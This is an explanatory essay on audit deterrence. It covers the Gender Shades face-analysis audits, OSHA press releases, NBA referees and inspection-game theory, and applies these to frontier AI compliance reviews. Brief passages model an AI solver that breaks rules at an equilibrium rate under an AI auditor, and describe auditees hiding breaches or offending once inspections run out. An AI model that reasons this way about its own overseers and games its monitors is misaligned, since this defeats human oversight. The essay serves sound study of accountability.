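# Do regular audits change how institutions behave? Deterrence by audit in public bodies and in AI

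## What is an audit, and how could the prospect of one change behaviour?

An audit is a check of conduct, or of a system, against a stated standard by someone other than the people who did the work. Accountants audit company accounts, and state inspectors audit town halls. Over the last decade or so, researchers, journalists and consultancies have also audited algorithms, such as software that ranks job applicants, sets drivers' pay or predicts which defendants will reoffend. Lawmakers have begun to require such audits. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of certain online platforms and search engines.

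The obvious reason to audit an institution is to find problems, but some supporters also claim that regular outside audits improve conduct before they find anything, because people behave better when they expect to be examined. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI developers who expect independent review may invest earlier in stronger safeguards. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) are more confident in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They think outside reviews are likely to make AI companies keep their safety promises, partly because employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

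They cite a single laboratory experiment for that last point. In *Audit anticipation*, Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer (2005) had 90 business and economics students prepare accounting vouchers, and those who expected an audit made significantly fewer errors than those who did not. But a student filling in vouchers is in a very different position from a company deciding whether to delay a product, and the experimenters list the use of students as a limitation.

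### Who examines whom

The *auditee* is the person, company or public body being examined. The *standard* is whatever the auditor compares the auditee with, which may be a statute, an accounting rule, a contract or a promise the auditee has made. An AI company's safety framework is a promise of this kind, because it sets out how the company will keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Homewood and colleagues want outsiders to check whether AI companies follow their own frameworks. Conduct that falls short of the standard is a *breach*, and a breach that the auditor reports is a *finding*. A *sanction* is a penalty that somebody imposes on the auditee because of a finding, such as a fine, a dismissal or the loss of a contract.

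An *internal* audit is carried out by a team within the auditee other than the one that built the product. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that many companies' AI ethics teams do this when they test their colleagues' systems. A *hired external* audit is carried out by an outside body that the auditee hires. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, engaged the consultancy ORCAA to audit its assessment for early-career and campus applicants. An *uninvited external* audit goes ahead without the auditee's consent. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), researchers studied Uber's pay and pricing algorithm this way, using people's legal right to see the data that a company holds about them. Government inspectors are also external, but they fit neither category neatly because the auditee does not hire them and usually cannot turn them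 away.

The literature uses audit terms inconsistently. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call any auditor with a contract "internal", so ORCAA would count as an internal auditor of HireVue. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, use "adversarial" for independent audits that the system's makers did not commission. Raji and colleagues note that work by journalists and academics is not conventionally counted as auditing, however much it has exposed. The everyday meaning of *external* is simpler and leaves out little that matters. An external auditor is a body outside the auditee, whether or not the auditee hired it.

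### Four ways an audit can change conduct

The auditee may behave better because it expects the examination. This is *implied oversight*, the influence that an audit has before any finding exists.

An institution may also change its behaviour because it learns something from an audit, even if it does not fear the result. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some advanced models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety issues the testers had identified. Homewood and colleagues observe that employees may tell a reviewer about failings they had not shared with senior management, so the auditor does not always have to discover the problem.

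Some sanctions, such as fines, give the auditee a financial reason to comply. Britain's data-protection regulator, for instance, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Others, such as dismissal or the loss of an election, change who is in charge, so the institution's conduct can improve even if no individual behaves better.

The public may also read the report and press for change. Among the cases that Birhane and colleagues collect, Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces after a *Financial Times* investigation. This route depends on publication, but according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), most auditing efforts publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because the client insists on confidentiality.

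Implied oversight depends partly on sanctions and publicity. An institution expecting an audit presumably fears a penalty or a bad headline. Without these threats, much of the effect should disappear, though perhaps not all of it, because people also dislike being caught doing poor work by someone whose opinion they respect.

The four routes should nonetheless look different in data. Imagine a housing-benefit agency with 100 local offices, whose staff wrongly refuse 30% of eligible applicants. In January the ministry picks 50 offices by lottery and tells them that auditors will visit in June. It tells the other 50 that nobody will visit this year. Each audited office receives its own report in July. In September the ministry disciplines or replaces the managers of the worst offices, and in November it publishes all the reports. Throughout the year researchers quietly re-check a random sample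 of files from all 100 offices, so they can measure the rate of wrong refusals without relying on the auditors.

| What changes conduct | When wrong refusals start to fall | Where they fall |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | January, before any auditor arrives | All 50 offices awaiting a visit, including those where the auditors later find little |
| Learning | July | Audited offices, mainly in the kinds of error that their reports describe |
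| Sanctions | September | Offices whose managers the ministry disciplined or replaced |
| Public pressure | November | Offices whose reports the local press or politicians take up |

Suppose that by May the rate has dropped from 30% to 22% in the 50 offices awaiting a visit, and has not changed elsewhere. That is a fall of 8 percentage points, or 27% of the original rate. Neither learning from findings nor punishment can explain the fall, because no report exists yet. If the rate then returns to 30% as soon as the auditors leave, that also points to expectation, because clerks who had learnt the right way to count a lodger's rent would still know it in July.

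The lottery matters as much as the dates because it leaves the choice of who faces an audit to chance, rather than to the ministry's suspicions or the offices' own wishes. With enough offices, the two groups start out alike on average, including in ways that researchers cannot measure. If a gap then opens between them that is larger than chance would produce, it is the effect of the audit.

In practice, an office that improves after September may be reacting to the punishment, to the prospect of next year's visit, or to both. The study of crime provides a further distinction, between specific and general deterrence. *Specific deterrence* is better conduct by an auditee that has itself been audited or punished, as when a disciplined manager takes more care the following year for fear of a repeat. *General deterrence* is better conduct by others who see that audits happen and have consequences,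 as when an unaudited office tightens its procedures after hearing about the disciplined manager. General deterrence is more valuable because it reaches offices without the expense of auditing them. It is also easy to miss when comparing audited and unaudited offices, because any improvement in the unaudited ones narrows the gap and makes the audits look less effective than they were.

### The deterrence argument

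Written out, the argument that the prospect of an audit improves conduct has four premises:

1. Auditees expect an audit.
2. They expect that an audit would find a breach if there were one.
3. They expect that a finding would cost them something.
4. They can change what they do.

If all four conditions hold and the expected penalty outweighs the gain from a breach, auditees will commit fewer breaches, whether or not an audit takes place.

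The first three premises concern beliefs. The *audit rate* is the probability that a given auditee undergoes an audit in a given period, and the *detection rate* is the probability that an audit finds a breach that is there. What an auditee believes those two numbers to be is its *perceived audit risk*, and this is what does the deterring. Perceived risk can be wrong in either direction. A threat of audits that never come may work for a while, and a diligent programme that nobody has heard of may deter no one. (Formal models turn the premises into a calculation of expected gains and losses.)

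The argument also fails if any one of its four premises is false, and there are reasons to doubt each of them in the case of AI.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that most audits of algorithms are still one-off evaluations, although researchers have long acknowledged the value of repeating them. If a company has had one surprise audit and sees no sign of a second, the prospect of being audited gives it little reason to change its behaviour.

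An audit may also be too shallow to find much. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of New York's hiring law which found that an audit can meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely. At worst, an auditee uses a weak audit to appear accountable without changing its conduct, a practice called *audit washing*. An auditee that knows how little the auditor will examine has a low perceived audit risk, even when it is certain to be audited every year.

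Raji and colleagues warn that audited companies could simply ignore the results. Many auditees would still feel some embarrassment, which is a penalty in itself, but a confidential report would cause less of it because few people would see the findings.

Deterrence by audit assumes that auditees can change what they do, which does not always hold. An office cannot follow a standard that it does not understand. Raji and colleagues recommend replacing a question like "Is there bias?" with a much narrower one, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of US fair-housing law. An AI system may also have failings that its developers do not know how to remove, even under threat of an audit. Auditees can also change the wrong thing. Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer concluded from their experiment that employees tend to concentrate on the points that management says it will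 measure. In the laboratory that was a reason to be open about the audit's scope, but elsewhere the same tendency can produce *displacement*, a shift of misconduct or effort to times, places or activities that the audit does not check.

### Fewer breaches, or fewer breaches found

The record that an auditor naturally keeps, the number of findings, is a poor measure of deterrence. If the auditor picks offices at random, then on average

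breaches found = offices × audit rate × breaches per office × detection rate.

Suppose the benefit agency has 100 offices, an audit rate of 20% a year, 50 breaches per office and a detection rate of 60%. The auditors will find about 600 breaches. The next year they find 300. Breaches per office may have halved to 25, but the auditors would also find 300 if the offices had changed only their paperwork, hiding breaches well enough to push the detection rate down to 30%, or if the ministry had cut the audit rate to 10%. Better auditors can also find more breaches even when the true number is falling. A test of deterrence therefore needs a measure of conduct that does not come from the audit itself, such as the researchers' secret re-checking of files in the invented agency. Such measures are expensive, and most audit programmes have none.

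### How auditing came to algorithms

The term "algorithm audit" draws on two traditions, which relate to deterrence differently. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces one of them to social science experiments that measured discrimination in housing and employment. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how these experiments worked in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, after new laws had banned racial discrimination. Auditors sent actors of different races, with similar incomes, backgrounds and scripts, to ask about the same kinds of homes. On average, landlords rejected the Black applicants more often and quoted them higher rents.

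Researchers later applied the same logic to software they could not inspect, varying the input and comparing the outputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS from outside. American judges see this program's risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. ProPublica reported that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future criminals as it was white defendants. That investigation and Gender Shades, a 2018 test of commercial face-analysis products, did much to establish auditing as a way to hold the makers of algorithms to account.

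The other tradition is financial auditing, which Lam and colleagues take as their model. The auditor has formal access to the auditee and checks it against published criteria, so that outsiders can rely on the result. The deterrence argument fits this tradition much better, because a company knows the audit is coming. A test in the social-scientific style is designed to observe ordinary behaviour and works best when the auditee does not know about it, although a landlord who has heard that testers are active may still behave more carefully. Much of the evidence that audits of algorithms "work" comes from tests the company did not invite, while the new laws mostly require audits by hired auditors.

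Reviews of the field show little follow-up to audits of algorithms. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened about 500 articles and identified 62 audits of algorithms in public use, 30 of them of Google. He classified the audits by the misbehaviour they looked for, the type of system, the organisation and the method, but not by what the organisation did afterwards. He also listed replication as future work, because frequent updates to the systems can quickly make a finding obsolete.

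Birhane and colleagues looked for the consequences of AI audits. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, civil-society groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They counted even media coverage of a neglected harm as impact, but still judged it "fairly uncommon" for AI audits to lead to concrete results such as a redesign, a recall or a new policy. Audits by journalists had the most impact, while the impact of academic audits was often unclear.

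Part of the difficulty is practical, because earlier audits can be hard to repeat. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), an attempt to repeat earlier audits of the platform, found that one study's code was no longer accessible. Without a record of the videos the earlier auditors had been shown, nobody could tell whether the algorithm had changed or only the content. Even audits that start a few days apart can produce different results, because different videos have become popular in the meantime.

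Birhane and colleagues define impact as change that results directly from an audit. This definition suits their purpose, but it leaves out deterrence. A company that cleaned up its product because it feared an audit, and then passed, would not count as a success. Research on financial auditing has had a similar gap for longer. The Smith School of Business research brief *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest* describes two decades of research that focused mainly on whether auditors can detect manipulated earnings. That research paid less attention to whether auditors deter managers from manipulating earnings, although deterrence has long been one of the selling points of audited accounts.

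## Does public naming change the company named, or its rivals?

The best-known follow-up to an audit of an algorithm repeated Gender Shades, the 2018 test of commercial face-analysis products. One of the two Gender Shades researchers helped to run the repeat in August 2018, and it included two companies that the first round had left out, so it bears on two claims about publicity. Supporters of audits say that naming a company makes it fix the fault, and the evidence for this is fairly good. They also hope for general deterrence, in which naming one company makes its rivals check their own products before anyone names them, but Gender Shades provides much less evidence on this.

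### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels photographed faces as "male" or "female". App developers buy this service from technology companies and build it into their own products, so its errors can affect many other companies' users.

The photograph collections that engineers used for testing contained few dark-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments have many women and, together, include members with skin from very light to very dark. A dermatologist graded the members' skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest grades as "darker". About 270 of the members were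 darker-skinned women.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. The products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces correctly, but their accuracy varied widely between groups. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft's product, 34.5% for Megvii's and 34.7% for IBM's.

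The pattern also held in the South African portraits, which the researchers checked in case the African parliaments had published worse photographs. Those portraits had consistent lighting and good resolution, and showed both lighter and darker members. Every mistake Microsoft's product made on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. IBM replied the same day, according to AI News. The *New York Times* published the names on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented their results at a conference two weeks later. People who find security holes in software follow a similar routine, telling the maker first so it has time to prepare a fix.

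### The second test

All three companies released new versions within about six months of the private warning. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through these versions on 21 August 2018. They also tested face software from Amazon, because police forces were using it, and from Kairos, a small company that had commented publicly on Gender Shades.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Darker-skinned women labelled male, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Change |
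|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | down 19.3 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | down 30.4 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | down 17.7 points |
| Kairos | No | no test | 22.5% | unknown |
| Amazon | No | no test | 31.4% | unknown |

Raji and Buolamwini's summary gives the improvement for this group as a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error". Subtracting the columns confirms that these figures are percentage points, not percentages of the original error. The distinction matters when comparing companies, because IBM and Microsoft improved by a similar number of points, but IBM eliminated about half its errors and Microsoft eliminated 93%.

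These falls are too large to be noise. IBM's product mislabelled roughly 94 of the darker-skinned women in 2017 and 46 of the same women in 2018. Results for others did not get worse. Error rates for lighter-skinned men hardly moved, because they were already close to zero, and error across all faces fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The companies could evidently have built better products all along, so the deterrence argument's premise that auditees are able to change what they do, at least, held here.

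### How much of this did the audit cause?

Some of the change might have happened anyway. IBM released its new version 66 days after the December warning, which is quick for a product that needed new training data and a different neural network. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, from February 2018, quotes Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, as saying that IBM had been working on the model for "roughly eight to nine months" and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. If so, the work began around May or June 2017, about half a year before the researchers told IBM anything. The short gap makes this believable, even though a company has an obvious motive to say that it was already fixing the problem. Puri also said that IBM had used the researchers' test to evaluate the new model.

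Microsoft and Megvii took 189 and 190 days, which makes it more plausible that the audit influenced them. Raji and Buolamwini suspect that naming several competitors at once helped, because none would want to be the last to respond. The one-day gap between the two releases fits their suspicion, but with only three companies to compare, it could also be a coincidence. Microsoft also had another source of information, because Gebru had joined its research laboratory by the time the paper came out.

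Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a true control group because nobody tested their products on the portraits in 2017. If Amazon's error rate was already 31% then, it did not improve while its competitors did, which would suggest that naming had a strong effect. But if the rate was 49%, Amazon improved as much as IBM without being named.

General progress in the industry could account for all of IBM's improvement but probably not for all of Megvii's. Software that guessed at random would get about half of these faces wrong, so Amazon's error rate probably started no higher than 50% and fell by no more than 19 points, while Megvii's fell by 30. Megvii may simply have been improving faster than the others, though, since the researchers did not choose Amazon and Kairos at random, and Kairos is far smaller than the other companies in the table.

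Amazon's face-analysis product still had a 31.4% error rate on dark-skinned women six months after newspapers around the world had reported that rival products failed on them. Amazon had the resources to respond, and if it had strongly feared being named next, its engineers could easily have tested for the problem, because the published paper contained enough information to rebuild the test. This counts against a fast deterrent effect on rivals. It does not rule out a slow one, since a fix begun in February might not have reached customers by August.

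The two tests document correction after exposure, not the effect of implied oversight. The companies did not know in 2017 that anyone was about to examine them, and the researchers had not promised to return. The correction could have come from learning or from public pressure. The private warning gave the companies information and the newspaper coverage added embarrassment, but the two came only seven weeks apart and every named company received both. To separate their effects, researchers would have to warn a dozen companies privately and publish the names of half of them, chosen at random.

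### What the companies said

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had cut error rates for darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20. It had revised its training and test data, begun collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The outside test results are broadly consistent with this claim, as the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14.

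IBM's account fits less well. It announced a nearly tenfold decrease in error, and its own version of the Gender Shades test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. The figures differ because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the outside researchers counted every answer. There is a case for IBM's method if customers discard answers below that threshold, but a reader who had only the press statement would have thought the problem nearly solved.

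Megvii had the largest fall in error but seems to have said the least, although the researchers looked only at English-language statements and American media. A company's statements after an audit are evidently a poor guide to what it has done, whether it says a lot or a little. The same caution applies to the principles on "trust and transparency" that IBM published in May 2018 and to the ethics committee that Microsoft set up that March. Nobody has measured whether either changed a product, though both are easy to list as effects of an audit.

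Amazon disputed the 2019 study. Matt Wood of AWS, the company's cloud-computing arm, called it misleading in a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Wood pointed out that labelling a face as male or female differs from matching a face to a named person, as police forces do, and that results depend on the confidence level a customer chooses. Wood also said the researchers had tested an outdated version, because Amazon had made "a significant set of improvements in November", after the August test but before publication in January. Amazon's own test of more than 12,000 images found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender labels across six ethnic groups.

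The first of these points is correct, and people who cited the study as evidence about police matching overstated what it showed. But Amazon was selling the gender feature, so the finding about that feature stands. If Amazon had largely repaired the product by the November update, it did so before Raji and Buolamwini published its name, so their study cannot have shamed the company into the repair. The company was already under other pressure, including from a test of its face-matching software by the American Civil Liberties Union that summer.

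Publishing research on bias in an existing AI product also exposed the researchers to "corporate hostility", as Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*. A large company can withstand a hostile exchange of blog posts more easily than a doctoral student can. If such hostility discourages researchers from testing a product again, the company has less reason to expect another test.

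### Later tests

The 2018 results might reflect software tuned to this particular set of politicians. The researchers had not given the portraits to anyone, but a company could have collected them from the parliaments' websites. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) therefore used 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities instead, with 20 celebrities from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had covered. In addition to gender, they tested each product on estimating the person's age, identifying the celebrity and detecting whether the person was smiling.

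The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the group that each product served best and the group it served worst.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Age | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Name | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

Products from the companies that had been publicly audited were nearly perfect on gender, while Clarifai's gap was close to the 20.8 points that Microsoft's product had shown in 2017. Tuning to the politicians' portraits is therefore an unlikely explanation for the audited companies' results, though celebrities are an easy test if their pictures were already in the training data. The results also show that Amazon's product had improved a great deal since August 2018, whatever the reason. Clarifai is a second rival, after Amazon, that had apparently not fixed the fault despite years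 of publicity about other companies.

Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points on age, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji, Gebru and their co-researchers suggest that outside audits may push companies to fix only the task that was publicly tested. That is plausible, but the age figures are weaker evidence for it than they look, because age had not been measured before and the gap may have been shrinking. Clarifai had a smaller gap, but it came within eight years of the right age only 55% of the time, and a product that does badly for everyone will tend to have small gaps between groups.

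In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry, on a more consequential task: matching one photograph of a face with another. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. So the repairs to gender labelling had not extended to face software in general, even though the publicity had been about all of it.

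Some companies eventually withdrew from all or part of the market. In June 2020, during the protests over racism and policing in the United States, IBM quit the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. By then, critics of face recognition had been citing Gender Shades in letters to companies and regulators for two years. The audit was probably one cause of these decisions, but not the only one.

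When Raji and Buolamwini returned to their study in 2023, they kept the main result but added warnings. They wrote that a narrow audit concentrates a company's effort on the groups and tasks being tested, and that the company may not improve elsewhere. They also drew attention to how companies found more varied training data. IBM had built a dataset of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr without its users' consent, and an audit that measured only accuracy would have counted the result as progress.

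Their study also notes that fairness was in the companies' commercial interest. A gender classifier that makes fewer mistakes is a better product, so the companies had little to lose by fixing it. Facebook's housing advertisements are a contrasting case, which *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* cites as an example of repeated inquiries finding repeated violations of anti-discrimination law. In 2016 ProPublica showed that an advertiser could hide a housing advertisement from Black users, and Facebook promised changes. When ProPublica tried again in November 2017, Facebook approved dozens of rental advertisements set to be hidden from groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers. Advertisers were paying for the ability to choose an audience, and one round of bad publicity was not enough to make Facebook police it properly.

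### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Better evidence on rivals comes from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for breaches. In 2009 it began to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The releases named the employer and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

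*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the threshold as a natural experiment. A factory fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 are likely to be about equally dangerous, but OSHA is much more likely to publicise the second. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each factory. If many such pairs differ only in the press release, a later difference between their neighbours must be due to the publicity. This design deals with two problems that Gender Shades could not. There are enough cases for chance differences to average out, and the fines are nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so their effect does not get mixed up with the effect of naming.

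After a press release named a workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed about 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Injuries also fell, which suggests that employers had not merely become better at hiding violations.

This is general deterrence. Johnson's evidence suggests that the neighbouring employers worried mainly about their own workers, who might demand higher pay, organise or leave if they read that their employer was dangerous. Such employers have a reason to act even if they do not expect customers to care.

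The figure of 210 inspections should not be applied to AI companies. OSHA's releases reported serious breaches that an inspector with legal powers had already established, and that inspector could visit any neighbouring employer next. Amazon and Clarifai faced no comparable inspector in 2018. OSHA also issued its releases repeatedly and by a fixed rule, so employers could work out what would put them in the news. Some audit schemes build in this kind of publicity. In Indonesian villages, auditors presented their findings at public meetings, and the European Union's Digital Services Act makes large platforms publish their audit reports. Gender Shades was closer to a single newspaper investigation, and employers might have taken much less notice of one OSHA press release with no prospect of another.

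### Basketball referees in the news

The other study concerns people who were already under close observation. In May 2007 the *New York Times* reported on its front page a study of National Basketball Association (NBA) referees by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers. The study compared the fouls called against the same players on different nights and found that players were called for up to 4% fewer fouls when the refereeing crew was of their own race. The league assigns crews without regard to the players' race, so differences between players could not explain the pattern. The NBA rejected the finding.

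*Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) found that the bias persisted in the seasons between the end of the original sample and the newspaper story, so it had not been fading by itself. In the seasons after the story, the bias disappeared.

The league told the researchers that it had not discussed the study with its referees or changed their training or incentives because of it. The researchers conclude that referees most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. If they are right, the referees changed because they had learned something, or because they did not want to be the kind of person the newspapers described, and no penalty was needed. The bias had survived years of close monitoring by the NBA. A reviewer who judges one foul at a time will not see a pattern that appears only across thousands of them.

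The measurement is better than in most studies of audits. It uses the ordinary records of games, which exist whether or not anyone is studying bias, and it includes a reading from just before the publicity, which was missing for Amazon and Kairos. But it covers only one league and one news story, so anything else that changed for referees in 2007 could have produced the same result. In July, two months after the story, it emerged that the FBI was investigating the referee Tim Donaghy for betting on games, and the league then reviewed how it supervised its officials. Referees who expected people to examine every call for signs of corruption may have become more careful about all of them, including the ones that had favoured players of their own race.

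## When should the prospect of an audit deter, in theory?

None of the companies in Gender Shades knew in 2017 that an audit was coming, so their repairs are not evidence of how the threat of one would have affected them. Economists have studied such threats since the 1960s, mostly for tax evasion, pollution and corruption. Their models give a rough idea of how frequent and thorough audits must be to make good conduct the better choice. In one of these models, a heavier penalty does not change conduct at all, and the way around that result also provides the best theoretical argument for regular audits.

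### The deterrence condition

The modern theory began with Becker (1968), who in *Crime and Punishment* treated breaking a rule as an ordinary choice. In his model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. He meant the model to cover every kind of violation, even traffic offences, and denied that it required perfect knowledge or very fast calculation.

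The gain from a breach, *g*, may simply be money that the auditee did not spend, for instance on pollution-control equipment, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005) note in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. Let *p* be the audit rate, *q* the detection rate and *F* the penalty for a breach that the auditors find. If the auditee is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, it complies when

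*pqF* > *g*.

Suppose a factory saves $10,000 a year by skipping a required safety check. The fine is $50,000, and auditors who visit a guilty factory notice the breach half the time. A visit then costs a guilty factory $25,000 on average, so the yearly audit rate must exceed 40% to deter it. If auditors notice only one breach in ten, a visit costs $5,000 on average. That is less than the factory saves, so it will skip the check even if it is certain of a visit every year.

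If the regulator raised the fine to 200, an audit rate above 0.5 would be enough to deter even with such poor detection. But in Polinsky and Shavell's model the fine can't exceed the offender's wealth, and legislators often set a much lower limit.

In the formula, doubling the audit rate has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, and added that no prominent theory explained why.

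Some breaches last from one audit to the next, which gives the auditor several chances to catch them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company with 20 controls on its handling of data. The auditor checks 8 of them a year and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is therefore 32% in one audit and 69% over three. These numbers do not support the paper's conclusion that the detection rate matters more than the audit cycle, because perfect detection would raise the three-year figure to 78%, while auditing twice a year would raise it to 90%. A better argument for improving detection is that automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. All these figures assume that audits are independent, but an auditor who uses the same method every year may overlook the same deficiency every year.

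Public officials often face no fine, and the main thing they can lose is their job. Becker and Stigler (1974) analysed this case in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, and Olken (2017) sets out the algebra in *Corruption Lecture*. An official who takes a bribe *b* keeps both the bribe and the salary unless caught. If the overall chance of detection is *d*, staying honest is the better choice financially when the job is worth at least *b*(1 − *d*)/*d* more than the official's next-best job. For a bribe of 10 and a 20% chance of detection, the job must be worth 40 more. Audits therefore deter less when officials could easily earn as much elsewhere.

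### When the auditor also chooses

So far the audit rate has been fixed. But many auditors choose whom to visit, and they would rather not waste a visit on a factory that is following the rules. The *inspection game* models the auditor's choice as well as the factory's.

Suppose an audit costs the auditor *k* = 2, and catching a violation earns the auditor a reward of *b* = 10, perhaps as prestige or a larger budget. If every factory complied, the auditor would catch no one and would stop auditing. Factories would then start to skip the check, which would make auditing worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, some factories skip the check and the auditor visits some of the factories.

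Each side's rate has to leave the other side indifferent. Factories are indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain, so the audit rate settles at *g*/(*qF*), which is 10/25 = 0.4. The auditor is indifferent when the expected reward from a visit equals its cost, so the violation rate settles at *k*/(*qb*), which is 2/5 = 0.4. (The two rates are equal here only by coincidence.)

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
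|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Penalty doubles to 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Auditor's reward doubles to 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cost of an audit halves to 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Detection rate doubles to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Doubling the penalty halves the rate of auditing but leaves the violation rate unchanged. The higher fine deters factories at first, but the auditor then finds fewer breaches and cuts back on visits until violations return to 0.4. Better detection is the only change in the table that reduces both auditing and violations.

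The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous and used it to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed fact of nature. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same result for an AI model that solves tasks while another model audits it. A larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often, and the solver's conduct depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs.

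In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) dispute the paradox. People in their simulations copy others who are doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium. Violations and inspections rise and fall in turn until, in a population of limited size, chance eliminates one kind of behaviour. High penalties make it more likely that crime disappears. But penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, and middling ones do worst, so the finding is hard to turn into advice. The result also depends on pure imitation. In the model, crime can't return once the last criminal has reformed, because there is nobody left to copy, but a real factory manager can think of skipping a safety check without seeing anyone else do it.

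A more practical way around this problem is to link the auditor's reward to the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether AI companies have removed people's data from trained models, and assumes that the auditor's payoff is the expected fine revenue minus the cost of auditing. If the factory auditor also kept the fines, the violation rate would be 2/(0.5 × 50) = 0.08, and doubling the fine would halve it. The drawback is that the auditor's income would then depend on violations. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops an older argument that enforcers rewarded for each detection may avoid intensive monitoring because they foresee that strong deterrence will cut their income.

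### Why regular audits have an advantage

An auditor who can commit to an audit rate in advance avoids the paradox. If the auditor commits to visiting 41% of factories each year whatever it finds, a factory that breaks the rules expects to pay 10.25 for a gain of 10, so every factory complies. The audit rate is almost the same as before, but the violation rate falls from 0.4 to zero. Doubling the penalty now helps too, because an audit rate just above 0.2 is then enough to deter violations.

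*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes such an auditor as a "leader" who announces a strategy and commits to it. The idea goes back to Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s on an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. Maschler assumed that the other side intends only one violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the result to several violations of differing value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material. The inspector commits to deciding at random, at each stage, whether to inspect. The other side then behaves legally as long as any visits remain, and violates at every opportunity once they have run out. An audit office should therefore conceal when it has spent its budget for the year.

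Committing to continued audits is difficult because successful audits look pointless. If all the factories comply, the auditor pays for repeated visits and finds nothing, and a finance ministry will be tempted to cut the programme. A law that requires audits at fixed intervals, or a public lottery with its own budget, means the auditor no longer decides whether to keep auditing. This is the main theoretical reason to prefer a regular scheme to one in which the auditor chooses where to go.

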